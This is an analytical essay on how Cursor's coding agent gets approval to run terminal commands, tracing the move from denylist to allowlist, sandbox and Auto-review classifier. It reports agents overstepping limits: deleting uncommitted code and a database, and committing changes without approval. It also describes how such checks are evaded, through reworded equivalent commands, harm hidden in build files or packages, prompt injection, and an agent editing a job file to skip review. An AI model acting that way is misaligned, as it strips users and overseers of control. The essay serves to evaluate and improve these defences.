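The argument against judging commands by their text starts from the fact that a list works by comparing characters. Cursor looks for an entry that matches the line the agent has written, and forum users report that it matches from the start of the line. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) defines a deny rule as a yes-or-no test on a command and its arguments, and notes that the answer depends on what the command looks like, not on what it does to the computer.

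The shell interprets the line only after this comparison. It determines which programs to start and what to pass to them, and two lines with different text can produce the same instruction.

Programs can also act on instructions stored elsewhere. A build tool, for example, follows instructions in a project file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build products and recompile the project. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. In one, the command deletes files that the next build will recreate. In the other, it deletes the source code and the project's history, because the build file there contains instructions to do so. Even an editor that parsed shell commands perfectly could not distinguish the two cases from the command alone.

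Finally, many different commands can have the same effect. A user who denies a deletion command wants to keep their files, whichever program might remove them. Chen and Lin therefore define an operation by the change it makes to the computer, so two commands perform the same operation if they leave the machine in the same state. A list entry covers one text, or a family of similar texts, but many other commands can perform the same operation.

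It follows that no finite list can cover an effect and still spare the user most of the prompts. A single entry that matched every command would cover every effect, but it would also prompt the user every time.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source agent. They studied seven file operations, such as reading, writing and deleting. A language model proposed other commands that might do what each list was meant to prevent, and the researchers ran these in an isolated Linux system and counted only those that had the effect. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command that performed it.

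The test counts a list as incomplete if it misses even one command, so a list that overlooked a single obscure program is grouped with one that overlooked two hundred. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about an agent that makes ordinary mistakes. They matter more for an attacker who knows the list and can steer the agent, the case Chen and Lin had in mind, because such an attacker needs only one gap. Their sample does not include Cursor, and it covers lists used to block commands outright, whereas Cursor asked the user when a command was on its list.

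Chen and Lin also found that the average list needed 217 more commands to block reading files, 54 more to block deleting them, and only 3 more to block changing their permissions. These finite counts are compatible with Backslash Security's claim that every denied command has infinitely many equivalents. Chen and Lin counted programs on one standard installation, each used on its own, and assumed flawless matching, whereas Backslash counted the ways to write a command. Someone could add the 217 entries, but the list would be out of date as soon as the user installed another program or the agent wrote one.

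### Would a better check of the text be enough?

The editor could keep the denylist but interpret each line more fully, as the shell will, before deciding. This would catch commands that are merely written in an unusual way, and it would add few prompts. But the editor's interpretation would have to match the shell's in every case. *ParseGap* (2026), a study of eight coding agents in commercial or public use, traced the failures of their checks to 17 root causes, and in 7 of them the checker had interpreted a line differently from the shell.

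A checker that cannot read a command at all is less of a problem if it detects the failure. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that parses commands before they run. In one test on 65 dangerous commands, its parser failed on 11% of those written for the most common shell, but according to the paper, the tool detected these failures. An editor can respond to such a failure by asking the user for approval.

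Even a check that interprets a command more fully only identifies the program it will run, and what that program will do may be written in a file. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Their agent caused the harm in 71.6% of the tasks without any check, and in 69.6% with the CARE tool, which passes doubtful cases to a language model. CARE did better on a different set of 682 tasks, where the danger was more often visible in the command, reducing harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 15.0%.

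Cursor first advised users to deny more programs, which is easier for some programs than for others. Chen and Lin found that lists tend to miss little-known programs, and a user can add those with almost no disruption because an agent rarely needs them. But lists also miss programs that can do several things. The median program with several uses got past 664 of the lists, compared with 281 for the median single-use program. Chen and Lin think people leave versatile programs off their lists on purpose, because the agent needs them for ordinary work. Denying them would close the larger gaps but bring back the prompts that the denylist was supposed to remove.

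One of their results is more favorable to Cursor's position. They had expected denylist authors to overlook commands whose relevant ability is hard to discover, but most of the overlooked commands mention it in a short, widely used help page, so a patient user could have found many of them.

The editor could also prompt the user whenever a line is unclear. Unclear lines would then need approval by default, which is the main advantage of an allowlist. The number of extra prompts depends on how much ordinary work looks unclear. If a quarter of the 196 harmless commands in the example were unclear, the user would see 49 prompts for those and 2 for the listed harmful commands, one more in total than the allowlist's 50.

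The definition of "unclear" also matters. A command that runs the project's tests is clear as text, but its effect depends on what the test files contain. If the editor treats every such command as unclear, it will interrupt builds, tests and scripts. Otherwise, the instructions stored in the files go unchecked.

Wu, Chen and colleagues measured how often this kind of caution blocks harmless commands, using a language model in place of the user. For each of their 102 dangerous tasks, they made a harmless version with the same request and command but a tool that did no harm. A model that was given the whole conversation but no information about the command's effects cut harmful outcomes to 17.6%. It also blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless versions.

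### What an allowlist takes on trust

Unlike a denylist, an allowlist does not let a command nobody thought of run automatically, but it still checks the command's text. An entry for the project's test command permits whatever the test files contain when the command runs, and Cursor's agent can by default edit most files in the project without asking. The entry stays in force even if the files were harmless when the user approved it and have since become harmful. An allowlist entry for the command in one of Wu and Chen's pairs would have let both twins run.

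The same thing happens when a program can do more than the user had in mind. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a forum announcement for version 2.0, gives this as the reason for the company's move to a sandbox. Cursor had observed that broad allowlist entries, including some for commands that seem benign, gave the agent "more permissions than desired". It could instead have built an allowlist with much finer entries.

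The announcement does not explain what was wrong with finer entries. One likely drawback is that they fail to match when the agent varies a command, so the user has to approve it. This had already annoyed the forum user who allowed a text-search program but still had to approve it whenever the agent added options.

### How the sandbox works

To open a file or connect to another computer, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which carries it out or refuses it. A sandbox is a set of extra rules that the kernel applies to a particular command. The editor sets the rules before the command starts, and they also apply to every program the command starts, directly or indirectly.

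In a sandbox, the wording of a command doesn't matter. If the rules forbid writing outside the project, the kernel blocks the attempt whether it comes from a plainly written command, a disguised one or a script nobody has read. One sandbox rule can forbid an effect that a denylist could block only by listing every text that might cause it.

Cursor's sandbox relies on the tools each operating system provides. Haugland, Betts and Gaitonde (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explain that on macOS they considered four methods and chose Seatbelt, which Apple introduced in 2007 and deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, containers could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Cursor writes a new set of Seatbelt rules when the agent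 runs, based on project and company settings and the user's list of files the agent should ignore.

On Linux, Cursor uses Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files, and seccomp, which blocks unsafe kinds of request to the kernel. Where Landlock is not available, Cursor uses the program Bubblewrap instead, according to its current documentation, *Run Modes*. On Windows, the Linux sandbox runs inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux under Windows. Haugland et al. say that a native Windows version is much harder to build because most existing mechanisms suit browsers rather than developer tools.

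### What the sandbox leaves within reach

By default, a sandboxed command in Cursor can read and write the project's files, write temporary files and read most of the rest of the disk. It can connect only to domains on a permitted list. Within the project, it cannot write to a few locations, such as the version-control settings, the editor's settings and Cursor's own configuration. Cursor probably protects these files because they can cause other programs to run code later, outside the sandbox.

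The rest of the project is open to the agent so that it can do its work. The kernel restricts commands by location, without regard to what the user wants, so a sandboxed command can delete a week of uncommitted work as easily as a folder of temporary files. It can also write faulty or malicious code into the project, which the developer may later run without a sandbox.

By default, a sandboxed command can read files outside the project without approval, except those that Cursor protects or the user has told it to ignore. A newer setting limits reading to the project and a list of permitted paths, but the user has to choose it or their company has to impose it.

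Reading files is mainly a danger if the command can also send what it has read somewhere. In its default setting, Cursor blocks network access except to domains on the user's own list and on a built-in list of nearly a hundred that developer tools need, including package registries, public code hosts and cloud storage services. Anyone can open an account on several of these, so the list has the same problem as the command allowlist, because a permitted domain name doesn't show who will receive the data. Users with secrets on their machine can remove the built-in domains and restrict reading to the project, but more commands will fail and they will see more prompts.

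A sandbox also helps only when it is running. According to *Terminal*, an earlier page of Cursor's documentation, the sandbox requires WSL2 on Windows and Linux kernel version 6.2 or later. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the sandboxes built into coding agents may depend on features that are missing inside a container. The sandbox may then fall back silently or fail to protect environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

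Some commands don't work inside the sandbox, and the agent may then ask to run them outside it. Haugland and his co-authors found that agents at first kept retrying the same command without requesting more access. Cursor changed the error message to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to suggest that the agent ask for more access. The company reports that agents recovered much better afterwards, but Cursor now sometimes encourages them to ask to run commands outside the sandbox.

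According to the same post, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and about a third of requests on supported platforms run with the sandbox. If the 40% reduction held for the 200 commands, the allowlist's 50 prompts would fall to 30. Cursor doesn't explain what it counted as a stop, or whether the two groups of users were doing similar work. People who turn the sandbox on may differ from those who don't. The 40% measures convenience, and the post gives no figure for the harm prevented.

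### What the classifier judges

Some of the most useful commands have to reach outside the project. The forum user who first asked Cursor to skip approvals was setting up a cloud server, so a sandbox that blocked access to the server would not have helped. Such a command has to be reviewed before it runs, and in Cursor's Auto-review mode a classifier usually does this.

Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the fixed order in which Cursor applies its checks. A command on the allowlist runs immediately. If it is not on the list but can run in the sandbox, it runs there. Anything else goes to the classifier, along with the user's current request and any instructions the user has written for the classifier. Because the allowlist comes first, a command allowed by a careless entry skips both the sandbox and the classifier.

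The classifier is a small model because it has to answer before the command can run. Cursor currently uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as a backup. Gomes and McPeak were surprised to find that settings with less reasoning were not always faster, because a model could take longer on a difficult case and still reach a worse answer. The classifier can also search the project and read files, including any script that a command would run. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can try something safer. If the agent still judges the action appropriate, Cursor asks the user.

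Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice for Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate check scans those contents before the agent reads them.

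Each design has a weakness. Cursor's classifier can check what a script does, but to do so it reads text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic's classifier is better shielded from such text, and it can still judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, because writing the script was one of the agent's actions. But if a harmful script was already in the project, the classifier receives only the command that runs it.

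### How often classifiers are wrong

Cursor's documentation says that its classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked and block one the user would have allowed, but it doesn't say how often. Gomes and McPeak describe the tests. They took about 12 hours of sessions by Cursor's own developers and removed repetitions, which left 6,122 labelled cases. Because the worst actions are too rare in normal use, they added invented cases in which an agent might read secrets, touch live data or follow instructions from an untrusted source. They also ran cases repeatedly, and when the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four, they took that as a sign that the policy was unclear.

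Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. Neither figure is an error rate. For example, a classifier that blocked actions at random could also block 4% of them.

Anthropic has published error rates for its classifier on three sets of cases. A quick filter that leans towards blocking runs first, and a slower model then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged.

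| Test set | Where the cases came from | Error counted | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions | Employees' ordinary use of Claude Code | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to send data out | Generated for the test | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

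The second stage reduces needless blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but the classifier then lets through roughly five more of the 52 overeager actions. It misses about nine of the 52 in total, a 17% rate that Anthropic calls "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that somebody noticed.

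In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It took something the user had said, such as a request to tidy up a code change, as permission for a far more drastic step. This error is hard to remove because people do give vague instructions and mean them broadly. Anthropic says it has not found a fix that does more good than harm. It recommends the mode to people who would otherwise skip all checks, and concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

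Independent researchers have tested the classifier on vague instructions like these. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer. Each request covered certain targets but not similar ones nearby, which the agent had to leave alone. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their test to be difficult and Anthropic measured ordinary work. The results suggest that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user says what they want.

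Including actions the classifier never reviewed, 81.0% of the unauthorised actions went through. Of the 253 actions in the study, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent could not find the usual program for a job, it sometimes edited the file that recorded the jobs and got the same result without review. Cursor's Auto-review could have a similar gap, because it covers shell commands, MCP tools and web requests but not the editor's own file edits.

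OpenAI's figures for a comparable reviewer in Codex are better, though they come from artificial cases. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by three types of prompt injection. Human and automated attackers in OpenAI's own tests still found ways to mislead it.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about auto mode's resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a firm it commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code in auto mode with the newest models, and none succeeded. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. Even if those were typical of real attacks, zero failures in 72 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4% on new ones. Willison, who reported the result, can't see how any version of auto mode would stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch a software package before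 running the tests, and the package steals data. The command looks ordinary and suits the user's purpose, and the harmful code is inside the package, where nobody has read it.

### Running the command before deciding

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose checking the effects and the purpose together in such cases. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container with the network switched off, after saving a copy of the container's state. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the saved state.

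On the tasks with harm hidden in a tool, 7.8% ended in a harmful outcome with Caper, which blocked 1.0% of the harmless counterparts. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% ended in a harmful outcome, but the researchers ran it with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic uses, so this doesn't measure the product as users have it. On the set of 682 tasks, the rate of harmful outcomes was 6.7% with Caper and between 14.8% and 18.8% with the five systems that judged by text.

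One of their comparisons is relevant to Cursor, whose classifier can read the files a command refers to. They had a model read those files and predict the command's effects instead of observing them. This reduced the harm further, to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. It could identify what might go wrong by reading a script, but it couldn't rule out harm. Cursor's classifier uses a different model and different instructions, and may well do better.

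Caper's developers produced the numbers, partly on tasks they wrote, and ran each task once. A command that has to reach a real server cannot show its full effect with the network off, and with the network on, any data it sends cannot be retrieved. None of the tasks involved an attacker who knew about the trial run. Such an attacker could write a tool that behaves harmlessly when it detects the container and does its damage later.

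## What Cursor changed, from version 1.3 to Auto-review

Cursor replaced the denylist in stages, moving auto-run users to an allowlist in July 2025, starting to run most commands in a sandbox that autumn, and adding the classifier in May 2026. Each stage changed which commands ran without the user's approval, but the changes didn't reach every user at once.

Cursor and its users often discuss these changes in terms of "the default", which can mean the setting a new user gets when installing Cursor, the setting Cursor recommends, or the setting an existing user has after an update. The last can differ from the other two even if the user has changed nothing.

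| Release | Users most affected | Ran without approval before | Ran without approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3, July 2025 | Auto-run users with a denylist | Everything not on the denylist | Commands on the allowlist |
| 2.0, October 2025 | New users on macOS | Nothing | Any command that worked in the sandbox |
| 2.0, October 2025 | Allowlist users on macOS | Commands on the allowlist | Those, and any command that worked in the sandbox |
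| 3.6, May 2026 | New users, and others who switched | Allowlisted and sandboxed commands | Those, and any other command the classifier allowed |
| 3.23, October 2026 | Users who choose the new option | Reading most files on the computer | Reading files in the project |

### The denylist disappears

Cursor probably released version 1.3 to everyone between 23 and 29 July 2025. The build that positron was using is dated 23 July, and Cursor Fan (2025), an enthusiasts' site, covered the release on 29 July. Cursor's release notes listed the removal of the denylist fourth among six small improvements, and the Cursor forum post announcing the version did not mention the removal.

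By default, new users still had to approve every terminal command. Users who had let everything run except a few listed commands now had to list the commands they wanted to allow, approve each command, or choose Run Everything, which ignored the allowlist. tumeden, who had wanted to keep only one program from running automatically, would have had to build a long allowlist or give up the check. Some users in that position probably gave up the check, though Cursor has published no figures.

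Users also had trouble with the allowlist, which the update kept. In the forum thread *1.2.4* (2025), Dak described receiving a test version of 1.3 without asking for it. The editor suggested adding two harmless-looking commands to the allowlist, and Dak agreed. According to Dak, accepting also turned on auto-run but not the protection against file deletion, and the agent then deleted working code that Dak had not saved to version control. Dak went back to version 1.2, but auto-run stayed on and the agent kept deleting files without permission.

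A Cursor representative apologised, said a coming update should fix the problem and suggested returning to the previous version, which Dak had already done. Months later, Cursor explained why it preferred a sandbox to finer allowlist entries, and gave one of Dak's two commands as an example of an entry that seems benign but grants an agent too much.

positron had kept auto-run off and also found it on after the update. Cursor's representative replied that the denylist was "being deprecated" and asked positron to compare the settings with the allowlist. positron mentioned a new menu that took over the cursor, so that pressing Enter while editing code ran the selected command instead. Perhaps positron accepted a suggestion this way without noticing, as Dak had done knowingly, but neither thread settles it. At least one person who had approved every command therefore lost that check in the release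 that removed the denylist for the sake of security.

### The sandbox replaces the prompt

Cursor 1.5 added desktop notifications for when the agent needed input, such as approval for a command not on the allowlist. According to Cursor's *Agent Autocomplete, Hooks, and Team Rules*, version 1.7 introduced the sandbox in beta and added hooks, which are scripts that companies and users can write to inspect or block the agent's actions.

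In October 2025 a user of version 1.7 reported in *Dangerous change in last update!* that the agent had committed changes to version control, although the commit command was not on the allowlist. A Cursor representative said that the sandbox bypassed the allowlist and was safer because it "doesn't affect your real file system". But sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, and the user replied that the commit was real. The user tried several combinations of settings, but each either asked about every command or let unlisted ones run. Another reply suggested turning on the Legacy Terminal Tool option, which restored the older behaviour.

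jrista, in *No allow list for commands in plan mode?*, lost the allowlist the same month and went back through one version after another to recover it. In the first version that restored it, no terminal commands worked, and jrista had to move forward again to one where they did. The user had left certain commands off the allowlist on purpose, above all those that discard uncommitted work, and also used the prompts as a chance to judge whether the agent was going in a sensible direction. A Cursor representative answered that some users had had problems with the allowlist and "the safe approach was to use a sandbox instead". jrista replied that other people's problems were no reason to take the allowlist away from everyone.

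Version 2.0 made this arrangement standard on macOS. According to Cursor's release notes, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, any command not on the allowlist would run automatically in the sandbox, with access to the project but not to the internet. The release also introduced Composer, a coding model that Cursor was due to launch on 29 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025).

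This was probably the largest change in what a new user had to approve. Previously, users with the default settings had to approve every command. Now most commands ran without approval, and Cursor prompted the user only when a command needed to go outside the sandbox. At first, the change applied to individual paying customers but not to teams or large companies, and models that did not support the sandbox still used the allowlist.

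Cursor now let users approve every command, run commands in the sandbox, or run everything without a sandbox. The old allowlist mode was available only through the Legacy Terminal Tool. In *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?*, Alex_Campbell complained of having to choose between approving every test run and letting the model do whatever it wanted, and threatened to cancel the subscription. Alex_Campbell did not mention the sandbox, but others in the thread had tried it and objected that the agent could still commit code they had not reviewed. Cursor's representative said there was "no timeline yet" for an allowlist in the new terminal.

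Updates did not change every user's settings. In March 2026, a user in *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all* was still on the setting that asks for approval every time and complained of too many prompts. Cursor's representative called the sandbox the recommended option. On Windows, the sandbox needed WSL2, and without WSL2 Cursor would keep asking about every command.

### An allowlist with a different meaning

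After Cursor added the sandbox, the allowlist setting kept its name, but an entry now let a command run outside the sandbox. Most other commands ran inside it without a prompt.

In February 2026, a user reported in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that a harmless command ran immediately in a test with an empty allowlist. With the Legacy Terminal Tool turned on, the same command triggered a prompt. According to the settings description, tools would run in the sandbox if possible and would otherwise "respect the allowlist or ask for approval". The user had read this as a promise that the allowlist still restricted commands.

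A Cursor representative confirmed that the allowlist was not applied in sandbox mode, writing that the sandbox was meant to replace the allowlist and that the interface made the sandbox look like a fallback. This goes further than the 2.0 release notes and Cursor's May 2026 documentation, where the allowlist still determines which commands may run outside the sandbox. In either case, leaving a command off the allowlist no longer guaranteed a prompt, which is what these users had wanted.

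Other users argued that the sandbox and the allowlist do different jobs. The feature request *Allowlist in sandbox mode* said that the sandbox limits the damage if something goes wrong, while an allowlist expresses which commands the user trusts. Its writer did not want the agent to change the repository or install packages without approval, even inside a sandbox. In *No option to use allowlist without sandbox*, one participant could not use the sandbox because the project needed packages from a private server and they did not want to give Cursor the password. They feared that the allowlist had become a feature only for large companies, then found it under the Legacy Terminal Tool, with their earlier entries gone.

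The sandbox does not protect a project from unwanted changes inside it, so these users had lost a check that the sandbox did not replace. How much this mattered depended on what they kept in the project. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user had opened the whole disk as the project and was alarmed by what the agent could reach. Colin, replying for Cursor, said this defeated the safety model, because the project folder is the limit the sandbox enforces. The user answered that some companies keep all their code in one repository, so even a sensibly chosen project can contain a lot of code.

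Some users wanted the denylist back. One, in *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, wanted risky commands always to need permission and safe ones to run automatically, and couldn't find a setting they had seen in a picture online. The 1.3 allowlist would have done most of this if the user listed only the safe commands, but it would also have prompted for commands in neither group. In a later reply, someone complained that the agent could delete project files in the sandbox without approval, and that the editor then offered no way to reject the deletion.

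Cursor meanwhile removed more prompts. *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, Cursor's notes for version 2.5, announced the removal of the setting that protected dotfiles, because it caused "unexpected approval prompts" when the agent tried to edit them. Copying a repository from the internet and installing common packages now worked inside the sandbox, which in version 2.0 had no internet access by default. The release also made commands read-only in Ask mode, which is meant for questions rather than changes, even for users who had chosen Run Everything.

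### Auto-review

On 22 May 2026, version 3.5 deprecated the setting that asks for approval every time, and new users could no longer choose it. The Cursor documentation advises people who want that behaviour to choose Allowlist and leave the list empty. Sandboxing also needs to be off, because otherwise supported commands can still run without approval. The same release merged the sandbox setting into Allowlist as an option, so the allowlist was no longer a legacy feature. This looks like much of what people such as jrista had asked for about seven months earlier.

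Version 3.6 followed a week later with Auto-review, a mode that, according to Cursor's release notes, lets the agent "work for longer with fewer approval prompts and safer execution". Previously, Cursor prompted the user about commands that were not on the allowlist and could not run in the sandbox. Auto-review sends these commands to the classifier and runs the ones it allows without a prompt.

The difference was greatest on computers that can't run the sandbox. On a Windows machine without WSL2, the recommended sandbox setting fell back to asking the user about every command. Auto-review instead sends every command that isn't on the allowlist to the classifier, which is the only check on most of them, and the user approves few or none.

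Cursor uses "default" in different ways when describing Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak write that the mode is the default for new users and that existing users can turn it on in the settings, so an existing user who did nothing should have kept the old setting. The documentation calls it the "recommended default". In the forum announcement, Cursor advised people who want strict control to stay on Allowlist and approve commands themselves.

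An existing user could switch to Auto-review by approving a single command. In *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux describes using version 3.8 with Allowlist selected when a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review" appeared beside the approval for one command. Clicking Run with the box ticked approved the command and also changed the setting for every later command. Boudreaux wanted the box unticked by default, and thought Cursor should not show it to people who had deliberately chosen Allowlist.

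A Cursor representative called the box "an intentional nudge", but conceded that ticking it in advance and letting one approval change a global setting "isn't clear enough on consent". The representative added that Auto-review did not run everything, since unknown or risky commands still went through the other checks, and that Cursor would remember the choice if the user unticked the box once.

The box was still ticked by default a few weeks later. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user of version 3.11 reported that the agent had started running commands without approval on 30 June and that one of them had deleted a database. The user had since switched back to Allowlist at least ten times. Cursor's representative said the setting was being saved correctly, but each approval with the box ticked changed it again. The representative did not say whether the classifier had allowed the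 command that deleted the database, but said Cursor was looking at how the prompt behaved and that Allowlist was the right setup for the user. A later participant could not find the box, so the box may not explain every case.

In another reply, Cursor defended the nudge by saying that most people on Allowlist click Run without thinking. If that is true, many of them will also accept a ticked box next to the Run button without thinking, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they wanted the new mode. People who don't read prompts may well be safer with Auto-review, which is a reason to offer it but not to change their setting through a prompt they don't read. Dak had lost control of the setting in much the same way in July 2025, by accepting a suggestion that appeared to concern only two commands.

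By contrast, the October release, version 3.23, added an option to limit reading to the project. The limit covers the agent's own file reads and searches as well as sandboxed commands. When the agent tries to read a file outside the project, an approval card shows the full path and the reason for the request. The older behaviour remains the default, and the option has no effect in Run Everything.

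### Two descriptions of the same default

In May 2026, Cursor published two incompatible descriptions of how terminal commands run by default. According to its security documentation, they needed the user's approval, but according to its terminal documentation, they ran automatically in a restricted environment.

Cursor has since changed its terminal page. In a copy from 26 June kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the chosen mode controls when commands run. According to *Cursor Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of documentation changes, Cursor had added a page on the modes a few days earlier and revised the security pages to present Auto-review as the default. In August, Cursor's *Terminal integration* also called Auto-review the default. However, the Cursor security page of September 2026 still states that terminal commands need approval by default and tells readers to configure the modes if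 they want trusted commands to run without it.

Cursor gives both versions on another page for companies. It writes that it requires approval before executing any terminal command by default, and a few paragraphs later it lists Auto-review as the default mode.

The description of automatic running is almost certainly the accurate one for new users. Colin said so on the forum, and the February test with the empty allowlist showed the same behaviour. The statement about approval was correct when Cursor published it in October 2025, shortly before version 2.0, and it remained true for computers without a working sandbox until Auto-review arrived. Cursor probably changed the product without updating the statement. A company's security staff who read only the security page would conclude that new users approve every command, when most commands run without a prompt.

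### Whether Cursor retreated

Cursor retreated in version 1.3, withdrawing the denylist after outsiders showed that an agent could get past it. Auto-run users who had let everything run except a few commands had to either approve more commands or drop the check and openly accept the risk.

It does not fit what followed, because new users approved every terminal command in July 2025 but very few by October 2026. In the earlier example of 200 commands, the denylist led to 2 prompts, and the allowlist combined with the sandbox led to about 30. If those 30 commands went to the classifier instead and it blocked its usual 4%, it would block about one, and the agent might then find another way without involving the user.

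The recommended setting may therefore interrupt people about as rarely as the denylist did. This estimate is crude because it depends on Cursor's unexplained figure for the sandbox, but the small share of Auto-review chats with any interruption also suggests that interruptions are rare.

Commands that run without a prompt now go through checks that the denylist did not provide. This is probably an improvement for someone who used to let everything run except a short list, especially against an attacker who can reword commands. Someone who read each prompt carefully has lost some control, unless they find the Allowlist mode, turn off the sandbox and keep the ticked box from changing the setting back. Cursor has also strengthened its older protection against file deletion. According to its documentation, the protection now covers deletion commands in the terminal, a gap that users reported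 as a bug in July 2025.

The denylist has returned in a looser form. After Auto-review launched, a user asked how to forbid a particular kind of command, and Cursor pointed to a settings file where people describe in plain English what the classifier should allow or block. This resembles the plain-language field that Cursor removed in March 2025 as unreliable. Unlike the denylist, the classifier can recognise a command that the user described but did not spell out. But an instruction to block a command only makes the classifier more likely to block it, so the command may still run without a prompt.

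## Guardrail or security boundary: what an approval list promises

Users who put a command on a list, or leave it off one, expect the editor to act on that choice. How much they can rely on this depends on what the vendor has promised. Cursor now describes its run modes, from the allowlist to the Auto-review classifier, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

A guardrail is a check that reduces mistakes, with no promise that it will stop a determined attacker. A security boundary is a limit that the vendor promises to enforce against attackers and to repair when it fails. Two vendors could sell the same allowlist with different promises, so the mechanism alone doesn't show which kind a product has. It is more useful to ask whether the vendor treats a bypass as a vulnerability to be repaired.

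### How Microsoft draws the line

Microsoft has published a test of this kind for Windows since 2018. If a reported flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise, any fix may have to wait for a later version, though Microsoft reserves the right to make exceptions. Microsoft lists its boundaries individually, and a component not on the list is by default not a boundary.

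Microsoft does not commit to fixing two Windows features that resemble Cursor's controls. User Account Control asks for consent before a program changes the whole system, and AppLocker is meant to prevent unauthorised applications from running. Microsoft calls both "defense-in-depth" features, which add protection but may have limits by design. It does commit to fixing Windows Defender Application Control, which has almost the same goal as AppLocker, so a vendor can choose to make that commitment for an allowlist. Even then, Microsoft excludes bypasses that use a program the administrator has permitted, so it would not count an overly broad allowlist entry as a flaw in the product.

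Microsoft treats defence-in-depth features differently from security boundaries because bypassing one does no direct harm. The attacker also needs a flaw in a real boundary or some other way in, such as tricking the user. This reasoning fits Cursor badly in July 2025. An attacker did need prompt injection to get in, but Cursor wrote that October that it was still working on that problem and that guardrails were its "primary protection". Without a sandbox, the list was the main defence for people who used auto-run, although Cursor promised no more for it than Microsoft does for a secondary defence.

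### What Cursor has written about its lists

In the October 2025 version of its security page, Cursor wrote that it did "not consider [the allowlist] to be a security control". Cursor had reworded this statement by May 2026, and again by September.

| Version | How Cursor described the check | Advice on reviewing commands | How Cursor would announce vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Allowlist is no security control; best effort, bypasses may be possible | Review every command | Advisories on GitHub, plus an email to all users about critical incidents |
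| May 2026 | Allowlist is "not a security guarantee"; best effort, bypasses possible | Review every command | Email to all users about critical incidents |
| September 2026 | All run modes are best-effort guardrails | None | Email to all users about critical incidents |

The caveat has stayed much the same, but it now covers the classifier as well as the allowlist. Cursor has dropped its advice to review every command, which suits a product that runs most commands without asking. It has also dropped its promise to publish the outcome of vulnerability reports, although it has continued to publish some advisories. On its more general *Security* page, Cursor says it will acknowledge reports within five business days and address them as soon as it can. It does not explain which failures it would count as vulnerabilities, and whether an approval list is a guardrail or a security boundary depends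 on that.

### CVE-2025-54131

Going by these statements alone, the allowlist is a guardrail, but Cursor had already handled one failure of it as a vendor would handle a broken security boundary.

Vulnerabilities in widely used software often receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that lets companies check whether their software is affected. According to MITRE's *Cursor bypasses its allow list to execute arbitrary commands* (2025), GitHub reserved CVE-2025-54131 on 16 July 2025, five days before Backslash published its post, and released the record on 1 August. In Cursor versions below 1.3, an attacker could get the agent to run commands that were not on the allowlist without the user's approval. The attack required a successful prompt injection and a user who had switched from approving every command to using an allowlist. The record cites an advisory on Cursor's GitHub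 page and gives version 1.3 as the fix.

The flaw scored 6.4 out of 10, or medium severity. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, noted no exploitation. The potential damage was rated high, but the score is also based on the attack being difficult, the attacker already having extensive privileges and the user playing some part. Such assumptions strongly affect the score. The security firm HiddenLayer later gave another allowlist flaw 9.8, assuming an easy attack that needed neither privileges nor the user's help.

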